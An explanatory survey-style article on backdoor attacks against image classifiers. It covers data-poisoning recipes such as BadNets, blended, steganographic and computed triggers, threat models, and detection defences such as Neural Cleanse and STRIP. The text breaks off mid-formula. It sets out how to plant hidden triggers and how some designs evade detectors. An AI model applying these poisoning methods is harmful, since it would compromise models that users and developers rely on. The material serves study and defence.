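# Invisible and sample-specific backdoor triggers, and their use against satellite image models

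## How a backdoor is planted in an image model

A backdoor attack trains an image model to behave normally unless its input contains a trigger, which is a signal chosen by the attacker. A road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs as well as any other classifier, but report a speed limit whenever a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The first demonstrations on neural networks, in 2017, used visible triggers. Much of the research since then has been on triggers that people cannot see or that differ from one image to the next, and some of it uses satellite and aerial images instead of everyday photographs.

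Such attacks are possible because few developers train a model entirely on their own. Training a large network takes a lot of computing power and labelled images, so developers have a cloud service do the training, download a network that someone else has trained, or gather images from the web. Each of these gives outsiders some influence over what the model learns.

### How labels teach a model a second rule

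An image classifier is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Pixel values go in, one score per class comes out, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. To set the weights $\Theta$, a developer needs a training set of images $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ that measures how far the model's output $F_\Theta(x_i)$ lies from the label. Training searches for the weights that make the total loss small:

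$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

Pixels and labels are the only data used to compute the training loss. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the training procedure has no other information to correct the label with, and using any pattern in the pixels that helps predict the labels will lower the loss. The developer then checks the model's accuracy on images that weren't used in training.

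A poisoned image is a training image that an attacker has altered to plant a backdoor. In the simplest case, the attacker adds a mark to a picture of a stop sign and labels it "speed limit". If the model ignores the mark, it will classify the picture as a stop sign, which increases the loss because the label is "speed limit". Training therefore favours weights that respond to the mark. Clean pictures don't have the mark, so the backdoor has little or no effect on the model's accuracy on them, and a held-out set of clean pictures cannot reveal it.

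### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described the method for planting a backdoor that most later work still starts from. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the original images. They copied a random fraction of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, gave it the label they wanted, and put it into the training set alongside the originals. Then they retrained an unmodified network on the enlarged set. To use the backdoor, an attacker adds the same trigger to a new digit.

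An attacker usually has to fit a backdoor into the weights of one ordinary network, because the user specifies the architecture and would notice any additions. These could otherwise include a second network to detect the trigger and a layer to override the first network's answer. The one network must therefore classify clean images correctly and also give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Gu and his co-authors showed that this was possible, which had not been obvious. They trained a backdoor for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and in every case at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. In a harder version, where every digit had to become the next one up, the error on triggered images averaged 0.56%. The error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the 0.50% of a network trained without a backdoor. Some filters in the network's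 first layer had come to respond specifically to the trigger.

Handwritten digits are an easy case because the trigger sits in a spot that is otherwise always black. The second experiment used a detector for US traffic signs and three stickers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. With each sticker, the backdoored detector classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues describe accuracy on clean images as comparable to the 90.0% of the detector without a backdoor, which is true of the averages (89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%). But for the detector backdoored with the bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might have noticed. In a test on one photographed sign, Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the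 detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The backdoor also survived partial retraining, in a weaker form. When a simulated user retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. For a network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when the trigger appeared.

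### Definitions and measures

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, a later attack that uses slight distortions of the image as its trigger, give the general form of what the attacker wants. For a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$, the backdoored model $f$ should satisfy

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(\mathcal{B}(x)) = c(y).$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the injection function, which puts the trigger into an image, and $c$ is the label function, which says what wrong answer should follow. For a patch, the injection function is

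$$\mathcal{B}(x) = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m,$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the pattern replaces the picture, and outside it the picture stays as it was. Nearly every design discussed in the following sections changes $\mathcal{B}$, and some change $c$ as well.

In an all-to-one attack, $c$ is constant, so every triggered image should receive the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, each class goes to a different wrong label, usually the next one in the list. Nguyen and Tran credit *BadNets* with both, but its single-target digit experiments changed the label of only one chosen digit to one other digit, which is narrower than all-to-one. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) call this a partial backdoor in *Deep Learning Backdoors* and point out that it can evade detectors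 built on the assumption that a trigger works on every class.

The poisoning rate, one of three numbers used to describe an attack, is the share of the training set that is poisoned. Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 100 for each of ten kinds of scene, and the target label is "forest". The attacker takes 100 images from the other nine classes, stamps a white square on each, relabels them "forest" and puts them back. The poisoning rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The share is much higher within the "forest" class, where half of the 200 images now show something else.

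The test set has 200 images, 20 per class. Without the square, the backdoored model classifies 186 of them correctly, so its benign accuracy is 93%. A model trained on the untouched data classifies 188 correctly, or 94%. The user would have to notice this one-point difference, but normally has no model trained on clean data to compare with. To measure the attack success rate, the tester leaves out the 20 forest images and stamps the square on the other 180. If the model classifies 171 of them as forest, the rate is 95%.

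The attack success rate and the poisoning rate both have variants that make published figures hard to compare:

- *Which images count.* Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave the target class out of the attack success rate, as above. The formula in Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey of the field, covers the whole test set. On that count a perfectly honest ten-class model scores 10%, because it correctly calls the forests forests.
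- *Which answers count.* Gu and his co-authors also allow for an untargeted attack, which succeeds whenever the answer is wrong. If, in the example, the model gives five of the remaining nine images some other wrong class, the rate rises from 95% to 98% with no change in the model. A trigger can also cause errors simply by covering things up. On signs with the yellow square, the honest traffic-sign detector itself dropped from 90% to 82%.
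- *What the poisoning rate is a share of.* Had the attacker added 100 copies, as in *BadNets*, instead of swapping images, the rate would be 100 out of 1,100, or 9.1%. The gap can be larger. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class and gave the share as about 12.5% of the target data. Counted against both classes in the training set, it is under 6%.

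Poisoning a larger share of the training images generally makes the backdoor more reliable and the model slightly less accurate on clean images. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues compared training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the digits were poisoned. As the share rose, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose, though 10% was already enough for the attack to succeed.

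### Three kinds of attacker

Attacks with similar descriptions can require very different things of the attacker, and later designs differ in these requirements as much as in how visible their triggers are.

The weakest attacker can only alter data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training set, such as an insider on a data-collection team. Adding about 50 poisoned face photographs to roughly 600,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate above 90%. This attacker is still a standard assumption. *SCR* (2026), a work on detecting poisoned images, assumes a malicious contributor who may change images and, if the attack requires it, labels. *CBV* (2026), which presents an attack on models that handle both images and text, assumes someone who posts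 a poisoned dataset in a public repository and waits for others to download it. Such attackers have to poison only a small share of the training data so that whoever trains the model doesn't notice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) puts that share at 5% or lower in the usual case, whereas a malicious model builder could poison the entire training set.

A data-only attacker may not control the labels. Someone who leaves pictures on the web for others to collect and annotate does not choose the labels, and the attack in *BadNets* needs wrong labels to work. Researchers designed clean-label attacks for this situation. Every poisoned image in such an attack keeps a label that looks correct to a person.

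A better-informed attacker cannot interfere with the training but knows the model, or at least the pre-trained network from which the victim will start. Saha and his co-authors studied this setting. Their victim downloads a public image network and fine-tunes it on new pictures. Their attacker works out how to alter the poisoned pictures by using that network's feature space, the internal numerical description it computes for an image before deciding on a class. The assumption that the attacker knows the network is plausible where many developers build on the same few public networks, but results obtained under it do not show what happens when the victim picks a different one.

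The most powerful attacker trains the model and hands it over finished. Gu and his co-authors considered this case, in which a user sends a specification to an untrusted trainer, tests the returned model on held-out images, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The trainer may change the labels, the loss function or the learning rate, or set weights by hand. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker has this much power in both *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), which gives each image its own trigger, and *WaNet*. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026), which targets a mushroom detector, assumes the same.

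An attacker who controls training doesn't need to hide wrong labels or visible marks in the training images, because the victim never sees them. Guo and colleagues observe that clean labels would only make this attack less efficient. An invisible trigger still helps this attacker after deployment, when someone might look at the model's input images. An attacker who can only alter data needs the poisoned images to pass inspection before training begins.

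*BadNets* does not fit neatly into this scheme. It assumes the attacker controls training, and some of its digit experiments adjusted the training settings to make the attack converge. But the recipe needs only images and labels, and later papers routinely use it as a data-only attack. The usual terms do not help much either, because Chen and his co-authors call their setting black-box, while *Deep Learning Backdoors* classifies the same work as grey-box.

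### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor attack compromises the model itself, so that a trigger in a test image sets off behaviour learned in training. An adversarial example is also an altered image that a model gets wrong, but it targets an honestly trained model. The attacker searches for a small change to the image that happens to push that particular model into an error. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any trigger, including a plain yellow square, because the model has been trained to respond to it, while the maker of an adversarial sticker has to use whatever pattern the honest model is weak against.

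In 2017, Gu and his co-authors also expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solved the problem of adversarial examples, because networks are meant to recognise particular features and treat them specially. Some attacks combine the two techniques, using an adversarial perturbation either as the trigger or to prepare the poisoned images in a clean-label attack.

### The clues a patch attack leaves

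A patch attack in the style of *BadNets* is simple and reliable, but it leaves evidence. Saha and his co-authors note that a person looking through the training images could find both the wrong label and the patch. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit looks like a mistake even to someone who has never heard of backdoors. The patch can also reveal the attack when the attacker shows it to the deployed model, even if it was hidden in the training images. Saha's own attack hides the trigger during training but pastes a visible square on the test image.

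The remaining clue is that every poisoned image carries the same pattern. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that this explains most of the success of the defences available at the time. A defender with no access to the training data can search for one pattern that makes the model assign any image to the same class. Such a pattern will be a trigger or something close to it. Making the patch fainter does not remove this clue, because all the poisoned images still share the pattern. Nguyen and Tran gave every image its own trigger to address the same weakness.

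Later designs remove these clues one or two at a time. Blending and warping make the mark hard to see, clean-label methods keep the label believable, and sample-specific triggers avoid repetition by varying the pattern with each image. Removing all the clues at once is harder. In 2020, Li, Ma and their co-authors judged that perfectly combining hidden triggers with clean labels was not yet achievable.

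By 2025, researchers were studying many kinds of backdoor attack besides patches. Abbasi and colleagues sort attacks by when the attacker plants the backdoor, what form the trigger takes, whether the labels are wrong, how the network represents the backdoor internally, and what task the model performs. Their survey includes attacks that edit a finished model's weights, or flip single bits in the memory that stores them, without poisoning any image. Image classification remains the most studied task, but object detection and semantic segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) are receiving more attention than before. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that filtering the training data and reconstructing the trigger both work well against a reusable patch with wrong labels, although many poisoned images may still get through in large, carelessly curated datasets. They consider both defences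 less effective when the trigger changes from image to image.

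## Spreading a faint trigger over the whole image

A sticker or square changes a few pixels completely. An attacker can instead change every pixel slightly, which makes the trigger harder for a person to notice. Chen and colleagues proposed this in December 2017 for an attacker who can only add images to the training set.

The attack targeted face recognition of the kind a company might use to open doors. The dataset contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from a public collection of video frames. A nine-layer network called DeepID, trained on the clean images, recognised 97.83% of test faces. The faces in the poisoned images came from a separate part of the collection, because the attacker isn't supposed to have seen the training data. An attack counted as a success only if the network classified the face as the target person with more than 85% confidence.

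### One photograph or a pattern as the key

In the simplest version, the key to the backdoor is a single photograph. The attacker makes five copies of it, adds random noise of at most 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale, labels the copies as the target person and adds them to the training set. In all ten trials, the network identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as the target person. This backdoor is very narrow, because the copies are so similar that the network only had to memorise one picture. The test did not show that a new photograph of the same face would also be identified as the target person.

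A pattern works on any face. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a cartoon or a pair of glasses, to photographs of many different people and labels them all as the target person. This takes more poisoned images, because the network has to learn to respond to the pattern regardless of the face.

### Blending, worked on four pixels

To blend a pattern $k$ into an image $x$, Chen and colleagues take a weighted average of the two at every pixel:

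$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets the strength of the trigger, from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the pattern. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise.

Take four neighbouring grey pixels from a smooth part of a photograph, and a pattern that alternates between light and dark:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
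|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 |
| Pattern | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Blend at $\alpha = 0.2$ | 130 | 83 | 136 | 90 |
| Blend at $\alpha = 0.02$ | 103 | 102 | 111 | 110 |

Each pixel changes by $\alpha(k - x)$, so the change is proportional to the blend ratio $\alpha$. At a ratio of 0.2, neighbouring pixels that were 4 steps apart are now about 50 apart, and the smooth area looks speckled. At 0.02, no pixel changes by more than 3 steps, which is very hard to see.

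The fainter trigger is also harder for the network to detect. Suppose a filter in the first layer adds pixels 1 and 3 and subtracts pixels 2 and 4. Its output is −8 for the clean image, 93 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 2 at $\alpha = 0.02$. Edges, skin texture and camera noise also change this output in clean photographs. If it normally lies between −30 and 30, 93 clearly indicates the trigger, but 2 could come from a clean image.

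Covering the whole image partly makes up for this. DeepID's input has 2,585 pixels, and a network that responds to the pattern across all of them can add up thousands of small shifts, while much of the ordinary variation cancels out. *TARE* (2026), which measures the cost of backdoor defences, found that 10 images with a blended trigger raised the attack success rate to 13.4%, from 2.6% in models trained without the trigger. Ten images with a *BadNets* patch had almost no effect. The two triggers differ in more than their spread, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

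### How faint the trigger can be

The attacker can choose one blend ratio for the training images, which someone might inspect, and a higher one when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues varied both. Some of their attack success rates were:

| Pattern | $\alpha$ in training | Poisoned images | $\alpha = 0.1$ in use | $\alpha = 0.2$ in use | $\alpha = 0.5$ in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.3% | 83.0% | – |
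| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 93.0% | 99.9% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.2% | 75.4% | – |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 83.7% | 99.6% | – |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.8% | 75.0% | 99.97% |

The network's accuracy on clean faces stayed above 97% in all of these cases. Chen and colleagues used a higher ratio for the random noise, but judging from example pictures, they also found the noise harder to see than the cartoon. At a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon shows up like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice.

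Their main claim for blending, a success rate above 97% with 115 poisoned images, depends on a blend ratio of 0.5 when the attacker uses the backdoor. Half of that image is noise, so the trigger is easy to see, though it was much better hidden in the training set. With a ratio of 0.2 both in training and in use, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 53.7%, and reaching 93.2% took 1,154.

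The four-pixel example suggests that a stronger trigger in training should always help the attacker, and the table shows that it doesn't. With 115 or 577 images, the cartoon worked better at 0.02 than at 0.05, although with 230 the order was reversed. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, offer an explanation. If the training trigger is strong, the model can fit the poisoned images while giving the trigger little weight, and that may be too little to respond to a weaker trigger later. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the weight $h$ depends on the training strength $s$ approximately as

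$$h(s) = \frac{As}{B + Cs^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants. The weight rises at first, peaks at $s = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. Success rates also peaked and then declined in ResNet-18, a standard image network, but that experiment used two classes and a patch of four pixels, so it supports the explanation for blended triggers only indirectly.

The number of poisoned images needed also depends on the network. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on VGG-Face, a network pre-trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer. The cartoon needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.7%, about five times as many as for a similar result on DeepID. The random noise needed only 11 to reach 99.9%, so starting from a clean network is not a reliable protection.

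Researchers still use the blended trigger as a standard test. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and got a success rate of 94.8% after poisoning 0.3% of the training images. But its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher the closer an altered image is to the original, was only 21.0 decibels, against 25.8 for a *BadNets* patch. Blending scores lower because its small changes to nearly every pixel add up, whereas a patch leaves most pixels unchanged.

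*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) made the trigger differ more between training and use. In the version tested in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026), the attacker divides the trigger into 16 pieces, masks half of them in the training images, and uses a blend ratio of 0.15 in training and 0.2 in use.

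### Glasses as a physical trigger

Blending requires the attacker to edit the whole image, which someone standing in front of a camera cannot do. Chen and colleagues therefore also used glasses as triggers. Their accessory attack pastes a picture of glasses onto each poisoned face. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of around 90%.

A combined version blends the glasses in at a ratio of 0.2 for training, so that they are hard to see, and uses them at full strength after training. Large or medium purple sunglasses again needed only 57 poisoned images to exceed 90%, but large black-framed glasses reached 7.25% with the same number. Chen and colleagues suggest that the thin frames change too little of the face for the network to learn the connection easily. With 577 images, every pair they tried exceeded 90%.

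They then photographed five friends from five angles, wearing real sunglasses and real reading glasses. They tested the attack on each person's photographs after adding the other four people's photographs and some digitally edited faces to the training set. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to work on every test photograph of two people, but the other three stayed below 100% even with 200. With the reading glasses, at least one of each person's five test photographs worked after 80 poisoned images. The physical attack is clearly possible, but five people are too few to say how reliable it is.

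### Hiding text in the last bits

In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) wanted a trigger that stayed invisible in use too. Their attacker is more powerful than Chen's and retrains the network before handing it to the customer.

Their first method is steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. A computer stores each colour value as eight bits, and the last one, the least significant bit, changes the value by only 1. To hide a text, the attacker writes it as bits and overwrites the last bits of the image with them. The letter "A" is 01000001, so its first three bits fit into one pixel:

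| Colour | Before | Bit to hide | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 138 (10001010) | 0 | 138 (10001010) |
| Green | 76 (01001100) | 1 | 77 (01001101) |
| Blue | 201 (11001001) | 0 | 200 (11001000) |

A red value that already ends in the right bit doesn't need to change. On average this is true half the time, so the changes to the pixels differ from image to image, even though the hidden text is always the same.

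Li and colleagues used the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 4,000 bits. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has only 3,072 values, so the rest go into the second-lowest bit position. A longer text makes the trigger easier to learn but slightly easier to see. On CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 5%, learning the trigger took 300 passes through the training data with a text of 200 characters and 11 with 600 characters.

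In these experiments the trigger only had to turn one class into one other class. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report high success rates for all 90 pairs of classes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the success rate for the worst pair was only 68.2%. Three pairs of classes from a German traffic sign dataset had rates between 92.6% and 98.9%. As a control, they changed the labels without hiding any text, and the rates were between 0% and 2.1%. This is good evidence that the network had learned to detect the hidden bits rather than just reproduce the wrong labels. The altered images scored at least 0.9994 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, though this score only estimates what a person would notice.

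This trigger's weakness is that its bits must reach the model intact. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that lossy compression, which discards fine detail to save space, can badly damage invisible triggers and substantially lower their success rates. The last bits of each pixel are especially easy to lose.

### Triggers computed from the network

In their second method, Li and colleagues compute the trigger instead of choosing it. They pick the neuron in the network's second-to-last layer that contributes most to the target label, start from random noise $\delta_0$, and look for a pattern $\delta$ that activates this neuron strongly while staying small:

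$$\min_{\delta}\; \theta\,\big\lVert A(\delta) - c\,A(\delta_0)\big\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p$$

$A$ is the neuron's activation, and $c$, usually 10, is the factor by which it should increase. The second term is a regularisation penalty on the trigger's size, and $\theta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the two terms. The search first raises the activation and then shrinks the trigger.

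A trigger's size can be measured by its $L_2$ norm, which is the overall change, its $L_0$ norm, which is the number of changed pixels, or its $L_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel. The $L_0$ trigger therefore alters only a few scattered pixels and is closer to a patch than to a blend. The network learned it within a few passes, while the $L_2$ trigger took more than ten. In one comparison on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, the three triggers had success rates between 96.4% and 99.8%. Traffic signs were harder, and the $L_2$ trigger's success rate exceeded 80% only once its norm was above 9.

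Software can find traces that people miss. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) examined how abruptly brightness changes across an image. Natural photographs are mostly smooth, but blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more, as in the four-pixel example. The paper's detector was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and on artificially altered ones, including random blends. It caught 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images with Chen's blended trigger and nearly all of those with the $L_2$ and $L_0$ triggers. On traffic signs it still caught the blended trigger, but it also flagged most of the clean images.

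### Wrong labels and a shared pattern

Every poisoned image in these attacks has a wrong label. Chen's 115 images are only about 0.02% of the dataset, but the average person in it has about 470 photographs, so the poisoned images would make up roughly a fifth of those labeled as the target person. Anyone who looked through that person's images would see that many show other people. Li and colleagues argue, however, that people cannot closely examine an enormous training set.

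Simple automatic checks did not help Chen and colleagues detect the poisoning. Counting the images per person revealed nothing, because the numbers were already very uneven. Removing the 5% of images furthest from the average image caught none of the poisoned images from the single-photograph attack or the blended glasses.

The pattern is also the same in every poisoned image. If a defender averaged many blended images, the result would be

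$$\alpha k + (1-\alpha)\bar{x},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the original photographs. The individual faces blur together, but the pattern $k$ remains at its full blended strength.

Li and colleagues tested their triggers against Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a shared trigger. When the $L_2$, $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ triggers worked on all classes, it found the correct target label each time, with one false alarm in each of two cases. It failed when the trigger worked on only one class, and when the attacker planted a separate backdoor for each of the 43 classes. The attacks escaped detection because of how many classes each backdoor covered; an invisible trigger alone was not enough.

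## How defenders look for a shared trigger

Making a trigger faint does not hide it from Neural Cleanse, because the defender works backwards from the finished model and never has to look at a triggered image. Other defences examine incoming images, neurons inside the network, or the training set. Researchers who design new triggers usually test them against these defences, so each defence's assumptions matter.

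### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, starts from a trained model and some correctly labelled clean images. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Getting a model without a backdoor to label every picture a forest would take large changes to each picture. If the model has a backdoor to "forest", adding the trigger is enough. For each class, the defender therefore searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign all images to that class.

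As in *BadNets*, the patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, but the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so that the search can adjust it gradually. For a candidate target label $y_t$, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the model $f$ gives the patched images the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, which measures the patch's size. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images. The method assumes a shared trigger because it uses the same $m$ and $\Delta$ for every image $x$.

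The result is one patch size $s$ per class. To find a suspiciously small one, the defender computes an anomaly index, which *BELT* (2023) writes out as

$$\frac{|s_{\min} - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 raises the alarm.

Suppose a model sorts satellite images into ten classes and has a backdoor that makes it output "forest". The search finds a patch of 15 pixels for forest and patches of 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 76, 80, 84 and 90 pixels for the others. The median is 71 and the MAD is 8, so the index for forest is 56 / 11.9 = 4.7. The index for the next-smallest patch is 0.9. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and the search had found a forest patch of 50 pixels, the index would have been 1.8, too low to raise an alarm.

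Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models. All had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. For a traffic-sign model with a white square of 16 pixels as its trigger, the search found a patch of size 14.7 in the same place. The defender can also use the patch to repair the model. One round of retraining on correctly labeled images that carried the patch cut the attack success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models. Retraining on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in the four *BadNets* models.

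An alarm does not prove that a model has a backdoor. *BELT* takes an index above 2 to mean that the model is more than 95% likely to have one. Wang, Yao and colleagues define the 95% as the probability that the size is an outlier, assuming a normal distribution, although they also take an index above 3 to mean that the model is more than 99.7% likely to have a backdoor. In a face model with 1,283 people, 23 labels without a backdoor also crossed the threshold. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search produced an innocent "trigger" for the class "airplane" that looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss an ordinary patch.

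Large triggers are also a problem, as in the example. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the alarm failed once the square was larger than 14 by 14. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual. If the trigger works on only one source class, the defender has to search every pair of classes. Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack, runs it with an extra term that favours smooth masks.

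### Checking images as they arrive

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks each image submitted to the deployed model. The defender blends the image with many clean images, one at a time, and runs each blend through the model. The model's predictions for a clean handwritten 8 vary when it is blended with a 3 or a 5, but if the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the model keeps predicting 7.

The defender measures this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several classes. For $N$ blends and $M$ classes, the score is

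$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i},$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$. A blend that the model splits evenly between two classes contributes 1 bit, and one that it assigns to a single class with 99% probability contributes about 0.08. Gao and colleagues explain the method by how much the predicted class varies, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. Confident answers that differed from blend to blend would also score close to 0.

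The defender flags any image whose score falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender scores clean images and accepts that a small share of them, such as 1%, will be wrongly flagged. At the 1% setting, Gao and colleagues missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or German traffic signs. They missed 1.85% on MNIST with a white square, although they write that the figure was always below 1%. The method still worked when the Hello Kitty cartoon was blended over the whole image at 30% strength, and it missed only 0.1% of triggered images when a small trigger was made 90% transparent.

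Attackers can train a model to be unsure about blends of triggered images by adding such blends to the training set with random labels. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the scores of clean and triggered images became similar, but the clean images' scores rose above 3 bits, which would itself look suspicious. A trigger that works on only some classes is harder to defend against because, although the scores of triggered and clean images still differ, the defender cannot set a threshold without having seen triggered examples.

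SentiNet, a 2018 method, also checks incoming images. It uses a saliency map to find the region of an image that most influences the model's answer. As Gao and colleagues describe it, the defender cuts out that region and pastes it onto clean images. If the model then misclassifies most of them with high confidence, the region probably contains a trigger. The method requires a compact trigger, because a large region would cover the clean images and carry over too much of the original picture.

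### Removing neurons that clean images do not use

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) try to remove a backdoor without first checking whether the model has one, so their method does not warn users that a model is backdoored. It builds on an observation from *BadNets* that images with the trigger activate neurons that are nearly inactive on clean images.

The defender runs clean images through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. Then the defender deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean images drops by more than a set limit. With a limit of 4 percentage points, deleting neurons cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face model and from 77% to 13% in a speech model. In a traffic-sign model, where any wrong class counted as a success, the rate fell from 98% to 35%. The attack success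 rate usually didn't drop sharply until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that evades pruning by making clean and triggered images activate the same neurons. They countered it by adding fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean images that changes the weights of the remaining neurons. Together, pruning and fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in some cases, while lowering accuracy by 0.4 points. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that pruning quickly reduced the accuracy of their traffic-sign model.

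### Looking for poisoned images in the training set

A defender who has the training set can search it directly for poisoned images. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a model on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image. They reduce each image's activations to ten numbers and use these to split the images of each class into two clusters.

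The procedure always produces two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. There are three ways to do this:

- *Size.* Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A class with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15.
- *Fit.* A silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. Values above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 are suspicious.
- *Retraining.* The defender trains a new model without one cluster and uses it to classify the images left out. If more of them go to some other class than to their given label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

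The third was the most reliable but takes the most computation. Cluster size can mislead when the attacker poisons many images. A class of warning signs with 30% poisoned images split into clusters of 71% and 29%, much like some clean classes. Clustering was nearly perfect on MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave only 58.6% accuracy, so the separation appears in feature space rather than in the images.

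Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare images within each class. They take the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of every image, subtract the class average $\bar R$, and find the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Suppose 95 clean images lie at 0 along this direction and 5 poisoned ones lie at 10, so the average is 0.5. Each image's score is its squared distance from that average, which is 0.25 for the clean images and about 90 for the poisoned ones. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. This method also doesn't detect whether a class contains poisoned images. The defender guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and removes one and a half times that many from every class, including classes with none.

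Tran and colleagues proved that high scores pick out nearly all the poisoned images if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W\rVert_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

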